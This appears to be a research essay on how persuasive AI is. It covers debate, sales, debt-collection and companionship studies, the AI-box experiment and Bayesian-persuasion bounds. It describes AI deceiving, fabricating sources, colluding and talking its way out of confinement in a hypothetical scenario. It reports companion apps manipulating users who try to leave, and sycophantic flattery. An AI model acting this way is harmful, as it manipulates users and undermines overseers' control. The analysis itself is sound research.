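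Both descriptions seem accurate. Speed counts under the working definition, so the AI was clearly better than these experts at changing opinions in typed conversations. But the sceptic is probably right that most of its lead came from the volume of facts it supplied, and that lead should shrink where extra facts are less useful. For example, more facts about pianos are unlikely to persuade a man to sell his late wife's piano.

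Letting debaters work in teams, with researchers giving them prepared text to paste, could settle more of the disagreement. If such a team matched the full-speed AI, the sceptic would have a much stronger case.

The experiments also took place in conditions that suited the AI. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and few people outside a survey would read several 300-word messages about a policy they hadn't asked about. The human persuaders were strangers to the participants. The AI led by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 among those who knew more. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the humans they tested.

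### Spoken conversation

Speech is a useful test of the sceptic's view, because an AI can't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o for roughly ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. They instructed the model to hold a position but didn't ask it to persuade anyone, and they limited each reply to about 90 words.

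When the model argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 10. That is equivalent to nearly 10 points on a 100-point scale, similar to the effects in typed conversations. Arguing the opposite moved people by only 0.38. When the model had no position to defend, it moved people 0.37 towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. The model may have been biased towards that view, or good arguments for it may be easier to find.

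GPT-4o flattered people or avoided challenging them in nearly every conversation. This had no detectable connection with how much they changed their minds, but they tended to find the model more persuasive when it did this. People therefore seem to be poor judges of how much a conversation has changed their minds.

In a much smaller test, Moore and colleagues had 24 people talk aloud with a language model while reading a transcript. The model also changed opinions more than control conversations did. These experiments show that AI can persuade by voice, but neither included human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI would beat a good one.

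*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers collecting overdue debts for a Chinese lender. A month after the due date, the AI had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers, and the gap was still about 5 points after a year. On the first call that borrowers answered, those who spoke to an AI were 21 points less likely to promise to repay, and they broke more of the promises they made.

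The callers date from about 2021, and AI callers are no longer so clumsy. The broken promises may be a more lasting problem, because people might feel less bound by a promise if they know they made it to a machine, however well it speaks. In two field experiments with another loan collector, *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* found that AI agents that didn't reveal they were AI outperformed human workers by 49% to 94%, provided that the emotion they displayed suited the situation.

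### Negotiation and sales

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 bargain by text with students at the end of a business-school negotiation course. They measured how the two sides split the surplus, which is the gap between the least the seller would accept and the most the buyer would pay. If the seller of a building would accept no less than £400,000 and the buyer would pay up to £500,000, the surplus is £100,000, and a price of £440,000 gives the buyer 60% of it.

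GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus when bargaining with students over the price of a property. But it was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from the role. In a job negotiation with several issues to trade off, where the researchers assigned roles at random, the students took 53.8%. Their lead could easily be chance, since there were only 40 negotiations. The students had also just been coached on that kind of problem. GPT-5 was at least competitive with trained students, but it had a clear lead only in the simpler task.

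AI and humans have performed more similarly at selling than at political argument. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, an AI sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, against the live-chat staff of 20 websites. 11.26% of visitors who started a chat with Javo went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who started one with staff. Javo told visitors that it was an AI, and cost 6 cents per conversation, compared with $3.40 for a human. However, Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the trial had no independent review. Visitors were also more likely to start a chat with Javo than with staff, so the two groups may have differed.

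Javo was typing too, so it should have won easily if only the volume of information mattered. Perhaps a shopper who wants to know whether a sofa will fit through the door needs one correct answer, not 37. The staff were also ordinary employees rather than star sellers. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) tested 15 general-purpose models on simulated customers, and in Chinese the strongest matched junior-to-intermediate salespeople but not experts.

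An AI can strongly influence what people choose without being a better salesperson than a human. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which one book in five was secretly sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

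Most of the effect came from the chatbot's persuasion, because people chose sponsored books only 26.8% of the time when a chatbot put those books first but described them neutrally. Still, people had little reason to resist, since more than 60% took a dollar when the researchers offered it in place of the chosen book.

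## Whether there is a ceiling on influence

People who chose a sponsored e-book lost very little by going along with the chatbot, but the boldest claims about AI persuasion concern people who have strong reasons to refuse.

### The strong claim

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a very intelligent AI would be dangerous even if its makers sealed it in a computer and only talked to it. He said it would talk its way out, because it could probably "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The strongest version of this idea is that a sufficiently able AI could convince almost anyone of anything.

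One objection is that a person can keep saying no to an AI. Yudkowsky offered to test this by playing a confined AI, with a volunteer as the gatekeeper who could release it. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours and agreed to keep the conversation secret. He chose not to offer real-world rewards for letting him out. If the gatekeeper refused to release him, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

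According to *AI-box experiment*, Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, and both of his first two gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games, with opponents betting up to $5,000 against him, and lost two of them.

Yudkowsky calls his results anecdotal. Because of the secrecy, nobody else can tell what worked. A volunteer who gave in lost the price of a meal, while a real gatekeeper might be risking everyone's life. His worse record in the later games might mean that people resist harder when more is at stake, but three games are too few to tell. Still, a human persuaded two people to give in when they could have won by typing "no" for two hours.

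### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that if extraordinary persuasion were possible, somebody should have shown it repeatedly, in different circumstances. Famous politicians have mostly risen to power once or twice, at times that suited them, and nobody has talked their way to the top of one country after another. Hypnotists depend largely on people who want to be hypnotised. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond that they succeed mainly by finding the right customers and approaching a lot of them. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that human persuaders varied little in how persuasive they were, and their AI tied with the best human group when limited to human speed and length.

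The best human persuaders may not be a good guide to how persuasive a machine could be, just as the world record for the 100 metres is no guide to how fast a car can go. A charismatic person also has only one face and one manner, which will put some people off, while an AI could be brisk with a retired colonel and gentle with his granddaughter. But if the limit on influence comes from the listener rather than the persuader, a better persuader may not get much further.

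Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argues in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that listeners are much harder to influence than most people suppose. He explained the evolutionary argument for this in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If listening usually harmed an animal, its descendants would evolve to stop listening, much as cave animals can lose their sight.

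Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs approach, which shows that they are fit enough to escape. The dogs can rely on this signal because a gazelle with a broken leg can't jump like that. Chimpanzees, who have little reason to trust one another, tend to ignore a person who points to help them find something. Humans accept far more information than chimpanzees, and Mercier argues that we can do so safely because we check it. He calls this "open vigilance".

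Leapsmag's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* says that people consider whether a claim fits what they already believe, whether the speaker shares their interests, and whether the speaker has been competent and trustworthy before. With more complicated claims, they also consider whether the argument makes sense. In research on AI persuasion, Moore and colleagues found that messages relying more on authority tended to persuade people less, both in their own small experiment and in 750 earlier debates. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if people discount authority they can't verify.

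Mercier also points to failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to *Not Born Yesterday*, a University of New England announcement of one of his talks. He thinks stubbornness is a bigger problem than gullibility. People who wrongly believe an election was stolen have usually heard the correct account and rejected it.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. This seems right, since someone can see through 99 scams and still lose their savings to the next one.

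Another problem is that people evolved to judge messages from those around them, not from machines. The interviewer compared this to junk food, which exploits tastes that once led people to a healthy diet. Mercier replied that even most overweight people miss their calorie target by only about 10%, so their instincts still work fairly well. But eating 10% too much every day makes people overweight, and small, persistent errors in belief could also add up.

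AI may also weaken some of the signals that people rely on. A long, patient, carefully written reply used to be a sign that somebody had put effort into it. An AI can now produce one in a second. People could stop treating such replies as a sign of effort, but this may take a while.

Mercier thinks vigilant people can still be persuaded. In experiments with logic puzzles, people who were confident of a wrong answer gave it up quite easily once someone showed them a good argument for the right one. An AI that was exceptionally good at finding sound arguments could therefore be very persuasive without fooling anybody.

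### Diminishing returns

Another reason to expect a ceiling is that people's choices depend partly on chance. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of the error in some tasks is unavoidable, and that humans already do those tasks nearly as well as possible. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

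As an invented example, suppose an AI can persuade 10% of passers-by to join a gym, and no stranger could persuade more than 20%. If each tenfold increase in the AI's computing power closes half the remaining gap, its success rate rises to 15%, then 17.5%, then 18.75%. A thousand times the computing power has not doubled its success rate. This argument depends on the 20% limit, and nobody has measured the real one.

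A limit on one method of persuasion does not necessarily apply to others. Bocconi University, describing research on single persuasive messages, reported that small models could already match humans and wrote of a "ceiling". It also noted that conversation might change this result, and later experiments found that conversation was considerably more persuasive.

Finding a persuasive case can also become harder very quickly as the number of available facts grows. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, considers a persuader who must choose facts from a stock to raise someone's belief above a certain level. Each fact can change the significance of the others, so the persuader can't just add up the helpful ones. Thirty facts allow more than a billion possible selections.

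Wojtowicz proved that this problem is NP-complete. Checking whether a given selection of facts works is quick, but most computer scientists believe that no method can quickly find one that works in every case. This may help explain why people accept arguments they could in principle have worked out for themselves. It also limits an AI. If it has to try every selection, each extra fact doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts. But this is the worst case, and often a persuader can pick the most favourable examples.

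*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that evidence has falsified, or soon will falsify, the predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The contest with elite debaters doesn't settle the prediction about persuasion, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to experiments in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to the £1 bonus for which the AI and the canvassers competed. Researchers can't ethically try to persuade volunteers to ruin themselves, so direct evidence may remain scarce.

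### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an economic model to calculate the limit of a persuader's influence over someone who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the persuader is trying to do.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which forensic tests and witnesses to use, and must report the full result honestly.

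Suppose 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty. With no investigation, the judge acquits them all. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so each is guilty with a probability of exactly 0.5, and the judge convicts all 60.

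She does this even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. She gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone, so the evidence has changed her decisions without making them more accurate.

A cleverer prosecutor couldn't do better. If the judge expected the evidence to make her more confident of guilt on average, she should already be more confident. So the beliefs she might hold after seeing the evidence have to average out to the belief she started with. Let $p$ be her starting belief, $t$ the belief at which she convicts, and $q$ the probability that she convicts. Her belief averages at least $t$ when she convicts, and can't be below 0 when she acquits, so:

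$$p \geq q \times t + (1-q) \times 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \leq \frac{p}{t}$$

The prosecutor can therefore get a conviction in at most $0.3/0.5 = 60\%$ of cases. This bound matters only if the prior probability of guilt, $p$, is below the judge's threshold for convicting, $t$, since otherwise the judge would convict without any persuasion.

The prosecutor gains nothing by investigating further after seeing the first result. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) explains that the prosecutor could have built any plan for further investigation into the original one. For the same reason, a persuader can't exceed the bound by having a longer conversation.

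Suppose the gatekeeper of a sealed AI thinks there is a 1% chance that it is safe, and will release it only if he becomes 95% sure. Under the model's assumptions, the AI's chance of getting out is at most $0.01/0.95$, or just over 1%, however intelligent it is.

### How to exceed the bound

The model assumes that the persuader can't lie. If the prosecutor reported every defendant as guilty, and the judge believed he was reporting the investigation honestly, she would convict all 100. But lying helps only if she underestimates how often he does it. If she knew that he changed one report in five to "guilty", but not which ones, 68 defendants would get that report, and only 30 of them would be guilty. The probability of guilt would be 44%, so she would acquit everyone. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a similar problem, in which readers can't tell whether an official report has been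 influenced.

The persuader can't conceal anything either. Suppose instead that the prosecutor could repeat the investigation whenever it pointed to innocence, and disclose only the second result. If the two results were independent and the judge didn't know about the first, she would convict about 77 defendants, even though the prosecutor had told her nothing false.

For the ceiling to hold, the judge also has to update her beliefs correctly. To convict, she needs evidence that multiplies the odds of guilt by about 2.3. If she counts the same evidence twice, evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.53 is enough. The prosecutor can then use a weaker investigation, which points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and about 46 of the 70 innocent ones, and get about 76 convictions.

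An AI could deliberately make a false claim look as if several independent sources confirmed it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tells a politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The politician's chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents are sending angry emails. But the AI fabricated the report and wrote some of the emails.

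The bound also requires the persuader and the listener to start with the same belief. If 50 of the 100 defendants were actually guilty, but the judge still thought that 30 were, the original investigation would lead her to convict about 71, including all 50 who were guilty. An honest persuader can therefore exceed the bound if the listener starts out wrong. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara consider a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work harder on a policy. If they have the same beliefs about the policy, no experiment will help the politician, but one may help if they disagree.

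The bound also assumes that the listener's preferences stay fixed. If the prosecutor convinced the judge that freeing a guilty person was worse than imprisoning an innocent one, the judge might convict at a 0.4 probability of guilt, which would raise the bound to 75%. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that many cult leaders try to change what their followers value instead of offering them a way to get what they already want.

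Finally, the model excludes bribes and threats. If the prosecutor offered the judge a bribe worth 40% as much to her as a correct verdict, she would convict at a 0.3 probability of guilt, which is her starting belief, so he wouldn't need any evidence. Disagreements about superhuman persuasion are sometimes only about whether to count such methods. Blackmail is coercion rather than persuasion, but anyone guarding a dangerous AI has to worry about both.

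The model is also hard to apply to ordinary life. One reader of *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong post that applies the model to persuasive AI, objected that defining all the possible states of the world is usually impossible in practice. A voter deciding whom to trust doesn't have a starting belief of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. The bound is therefore more useful for understanding where a persuader's power comes from than for predicting how many people an AI could convince.

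### Trust that an AI has earned

The post about the politician and the adviser takes a middle position. It argues that very capable AIs could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning on a loyal colleague, but it doesn't claim they could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. Its author doubts that an AI would need to be that persuasive to achieve its goals.

In this scenario, it has become sensible for the politician to trust the AI, which has given excellent advice for a long time and doesn't behave like a salesman. When the politician ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

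Suppose the politician thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and that the AI is right about such things 99% of the time. If the AI says the adviser is disloyal, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 50%. An AI could be honest about everything else and use the trust it earned to tell one important lie. Open vigilance might not help much, because the AI is competent and has earned its reputation.

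The scenario is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the AI is trying to deceive people and that nobody has taken precautions. A rival AI that the politician trusted equally might expose the lie, but according to the post, the two might collude, or the politician might not know which to believe. Checking the AI's claims also takes time, and politicians who check everything may lose to rivals who don't.

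### When a slight advantage is enough

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky gives people who want to keep an AI in a box the standard reply that humans are not secure systems. *Slightly super persuasion will do* describes a debate with a friend who thought comparing humans to computers was misleading, because a hacker can take over a computer in a moment, while people notice strange events, adapt and push back.

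The post replies that an AI could fail many times and still succeed. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could also wait for the right moment. It wouldn't have to persuade the whole public either, since a few well-placed people, such as the heads of AI companies, might be enough. The sceptics' point about salespeople supports this reply, because an AI can easily make many attempts.

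Suppose a fraudster writes to 50 employees of a company, hoping that one will hand over a password. Each attempt has only a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$$

A persuader who succeeds 2% of the time is therefore more likely than not to get in. If a slightly better one succeeds 4% of the time, the chance rises to 87%.

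How much a fraudster gains by writing to more people depends heavily on how independently they react. Colleagues attend the same security training and talk to each other, so if one sees through a message, the others probably will too. In the extreme case, a message fools either everyone or no one, and writing to 50 people gives the fraudster the same 2% chance of success as writing to one.

The calculation also ignores the possibility that someone will raise the alarm. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success and a 5% chance that the employee reports it, after which the company blocks the fraudster. The other 93% of the time, nothing happens and the fraudster tries again. Only the 7% of attempts that end the matter affect who wins, so even with unlimited attempts, the chance of a success before any report is:

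$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.05} \approx 29\%$$

A fraudster who approaches 50 people has a 28% chance of succeeding before being reported, and approaching thousands more would add only about one percentage point. Becoming more convincing or less suspicious would help much more. Either doubling the success rate from 2% to 4% or halving the reporting rate from 5% to 2.5% would raise the chance to 44%.

This is good news for a company that makes reporting easy and acts on reports quickly. It is less reassuring for politics, where a voter who notices an attempt at manipulation may have nobody to report it to, and a warning may not reach the next target. The value of a slight advantage therefore depends on both how often people give in and how they respond to failed attempts.

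### What the sceptics leave open

The sceptical arguments make it very unlikely that any AI could convince anyone of anything in a single conversation. They are strongest when the listener knows what the persuader wants, has good reasons to refuse and can check what it says. If Yudkowsky's gatekeeper meets these conditions, the AI will probably stay in its box.

An AI could fall far short of convincing everyone and still be much more persuasive than any human. The sceptics haven't shown that the best human persuaders are close to the limit, and the bound on honest persuasion doesn't apply when people believe lies or come to want different things. Most evidence for a low ceiling comes from short encounters and mass campaigns, in which the persuader is a stranger, and people are generally less guarded with someone they have confided in for years.

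## Bonding with people

Some people already feel closer to a chatbot than to their friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which users of the companion chatbot Replika rated it closer to them than anyone except a family member. Users of ChatGPT, which was built as an assistant, rated it below all their human relationships. The difference may come from Replika's design, the kind of person who signs up for a companion, or both.

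### How people grow close to an AI

Social penetration theory is a long-standing account of how strangers become close. People start with safe subjects and reveal more as the other person does the same. A woman tells a new colleague that she is tired. He admits that he has slept badly since his divorce, so she tells him that her own marriage is in trouble. Each of them takes a small risk by confiding, and a kind reply makes it feel safer to confide again.

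Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, point out that people tend to tell chatbots very personal things, including some they wouldn't tell another human. The chatbot can respond in kind with little effort or risk, because it can produce a painful memory in a second and has no secrets for the user to repeat.

Telling someone a secret brings people closer only if the reply makes the speaker feel understood. Even a simple program can do this. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) recounts the story of ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum created in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

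Modern chatbots can do far more than earlier ones to make people feel understood. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports that people felt closer to a model when it was warmer, more competent or more empathetic, and that warmth had the largest effect.

A chatbot is also available at any hour, and the user needn't worry about waking or boring it. Many people expect it to be less judgemental too. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked 1,894 people what they would expect from telling a human or an AI about an emotional experience. They expected more support from the human but also more judgement, and the difference in expected judgement was larger.

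Memory can make a series of conversations feel like a relationship. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues list three features of human relationships that people might look for in an AI: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither side could be replaced without changing the relationship, and past conversations shape later ones. A chatbot that asks how yesterday's job interview went has the third feature. It also becomes harder to replace, because a rival chatbot has no record of the interview.

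Flattery makes it easier for an AI to bond with people. If a man quarrels with his sister, a friend may tell him he was rude to her, while a sycophantic chatbot tells him he had every right to be angry. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) argues that such chatbots make people feel understood without the usual work of explaining, listening and taking risks. Friends still require that work, so they may come to seem disappointing by comparison. The effects were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties.

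The user also contributes a lot to the bond. Hwang and colleagues had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. People used to bonding with an AI can apparently start to bond with a generic chatbot too.

### What "superhuman" could mean for a bond

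An AI might surpass humans by making people feel closer to it than they feel to anyone else. The Replika survey comes close to testing this, but it doesn't compare the chatbot with the best humans. A man with two distant friends and a cold brother can feel closer to a chatbot than to any of them even if it is only fairly pleasant. A fair test would randomly assign people to spend the same amount of time with either an AI or an unusually likeable human.

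An AI might instead form ordinary close bonds unusually fast. Speed matters less to someone who wants a lifelong friend than to a fraudster, who may have only a few weeks before the victim's family notices.

An AI could also maintain more bonds at once than a person could. Someone who gave each close friend three hours a week would run out of waking hours at about 37 friends, while the companion service Character.AI has 28 million active users. But the number of bonds is a measure of reach, which doesn't by itself count towards the working definition.

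Finally, an AI might do people more good than a human friend would. This is probably what matters most to the user, but it is separate from skill at bonding. People can become deeply attached to someone who is bad for them, so attachment doesn't show that a relationship is doing them good.

Researchers can test all of these by studying the person, whatever the AI does or doesn't feel.

### Fifteen minutes with a stranger

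*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 492 students in Germany did a 15-minute online exercise that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close quickly. Each student and a partner answered the same eight questions, one at a time, and read each other's answers. Some students got small-talk questions, and others got "deep talk" questions about subjects such as their most treasured memory. Afterwards, the students showed how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

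The partners' answers were all prepared in advance, and random pauses made the exchange seem live. For the human answers, the researchers had collected responses from students in a laboratory and used those of three men and three women. For the AI answers, they had PaLM 2, a Google model, invent six students in February 2024 and reply as each of them.

When the researchers told participants their partner was human, deep talk with the AI produced an average closeness of 4.48, compared with 3.85 for real humans. In small talk, the average was higher for humans (4.33) than for the AI (3.82), but that difference could be due to chance.

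The AI's answers in deep talk were about as long as the humans', so its lead there didn't come from writing more, as its lead in political persuasion largely seems to have done. Its answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, which the researchers used as a measure of self-disclosure. Students felt closer to partners who scored higher on this measure, but the correlation was only 0.24, so the measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in closeness.

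The AI also had an unfair advantage because it could make up its treasured memories, while the students had to draw on their own lives and risk embarrassment in front of a stranger. A novelist allowed to invent a past might have done better than both.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers told some students that their deep-talk partner was an AI. These students wrote shorter answers and felt less close to their partner than students told it was human (3.72 compared with 4.17), whether a human or an AI wrote the replies. The averages imply that human and AI replies labelled as AI produced about the same closeness, roughly 3.7. Kleinert and colleagues therefore say that the AI outperformed humans only when students thought it was human. The averages fit that claim, but a direct test of whether the label changed the size of the AI's lead was inconclusive.

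The pre-written replies limit the finding more than the label does. A partner who has already finished writing can't ask a follow-up question, notice that an answer sounds sad, or drop a subject that makes someone uncomfortable. These are large parts of making friends, and neither the AI nor the humans could do them in this experiment. It compared two sets of short autobiographical texts, so it doesn't show whether an AI or a human would respond better to someone in a live conversation. The human texts also came from six ordinary students, who had no particular reason to try to be liked.

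Shi and colleagues used live conversations. People first chose whether they would rather tell a human or an AI about a recent emotional experience. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, told them which it was, and gave them five minutes to chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The humans were other participants who, like the AI, were told to be supportive.

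People who had chosen an AI rated its support above a human's, but people who had chosen a human did not. Earlier experiments had mostly found AI better at writing short empathic messages, usually when the recipients didn't know who had written them and couldn't choose between an AI and a human. The live result suggests an AI can support people who are open to it better than an ordinary stranger can. The live experiment didn't include exceptionally good listeners, and five minutes is too short to show whether a bond would form.

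Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whatever they had originally chosen. Someone who turns to a chatbot only because no friend is free may therefore come to prefer it.

### An adjustable dose of friendliness

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after the first conversation by giving people different "doses" of relationship-seeking AI for a month. Such an AI shows personality and emotion, discloses things about itself and signals that it cares about the user.

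The researchers controlled the dose with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers that represent what it has read. The researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and the other cold and formal. They used these to train a list of numbers, $v$, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it at one layer and less likely when they subtracted it:

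$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's normal output, $h'$ is the altered output, and $\lambda$ is the dose. The model behaves as usual at $\lambda = 0$, is most relationship-seeking at $+1$, and is most distant at $-1$. The trials used doses of $-1$, $-0.5$, $0$, $+0.5$ and $+1$.

Telling the model to be friendly would have been easier, but a user can undo such an instruction. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a change of style halfway through, models with written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

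The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, and 1,996 of them had at least one conversation with the steered model, a version of Meta's Llama. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose, either emotional or political topics, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

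The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings that people gave repeatedly are averaged over the month. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Effect of relationship-seeking AI (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
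| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Appeal and attachment peaked at a moderate dose of friendliness, 0.5, and were lower at the full dose. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a difficult childhood may put people off in a similar way. Companies seem to be approaching the most effective dose. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about 0.3.

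Surprisingly, memory had no detectable effect on how much people liked the AI, although they clearly noticed it and it made them see the AI as slightly more like a friend. This counts against the idea that memory is essential to early bonding. It is weaker evidence about long relationships, because four weeks of these sessions add up to less than four hours of conversation.

The experiment can't fully establish whether people grew attached to the model because of its friendliness or because it flattered and agreed with them. In tests across a slightly wider range of doses, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest.

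### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (being motivated to seek it out). The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. A smoker may get little pleasure from the tenth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to buy more.

Kirk and colleagues found signs of a similar split. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding AI. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because the relationship-seeking AI had become less appealing and the relationship-avoiding AI more appealing. Meanwhile, people became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, and this sadness grew faster with relationship-seeking AI.

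Fading excitement and growing attachment can be healthy, as in many good marriages. But couples usually come to know each other better, while participants felt less connected and understood as the weeks passed, especially with the friendlier AI.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. They were also about to lose a paid daily task, which may have made them sad whatever they thought of the AI. But losing the task can't easily explain the difference between doses, since everyone's payments were ending.

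At the end of the trials, people could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two trials. Goodbyes were most common when the AI was moderately friendly, but they were also fairly common when it was coldest, so friendliness made no clear difference on average.

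Liking and wanting split in only a minority of people. They rose together for 45% and fell together for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without wanting it more, and 23% wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person would show this last pattern for every 23 who used relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding AI. The estimate was one for every 11 among people who also discussed emotional rather than political topics.

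These are early signs of dependence at most. The researchers measured "wanting" by sadness, and someone can be sad that a holiday is over without being dependent on holidays. The evidence would be more convincing if, after the study ended, people paid for the AI or gave up sleep or friends for it.

The relationship-seeking AI slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. It had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health, measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The estimates were precise enough that any average benefit was probably very small. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

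All of these comparisons are between one AI and another. They show that companies can adjust how attached people become to an AI, but not that an AI can inspire more attachment than a human who talks to people for ten minutes a day.

### When the user says goodbye

Companies that make money from subscriptions and advertising have a reason to keep people talking whether or not they are enjoying it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

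In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 27% for Character.AI and 14% for Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something interesting to come, pressing the user to answer a question, and role-playing physical restraint. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

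The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, after which they could leave or keep chatting. Those who got a polite goodbye in return stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages. Those who were told that the AI had one more thing to say before they left stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. A needy reply, in which the AI claimed to exist solely for the user, kept people for 42 seconds.

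Curiosity explained why people stayed when the AI hinted that it had more to say, and anger led people to send extra messages, often to object. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. Many were being polite. For example, one person whose chatbot had described grabbing them by the arm offered to come back after eight in the evening.

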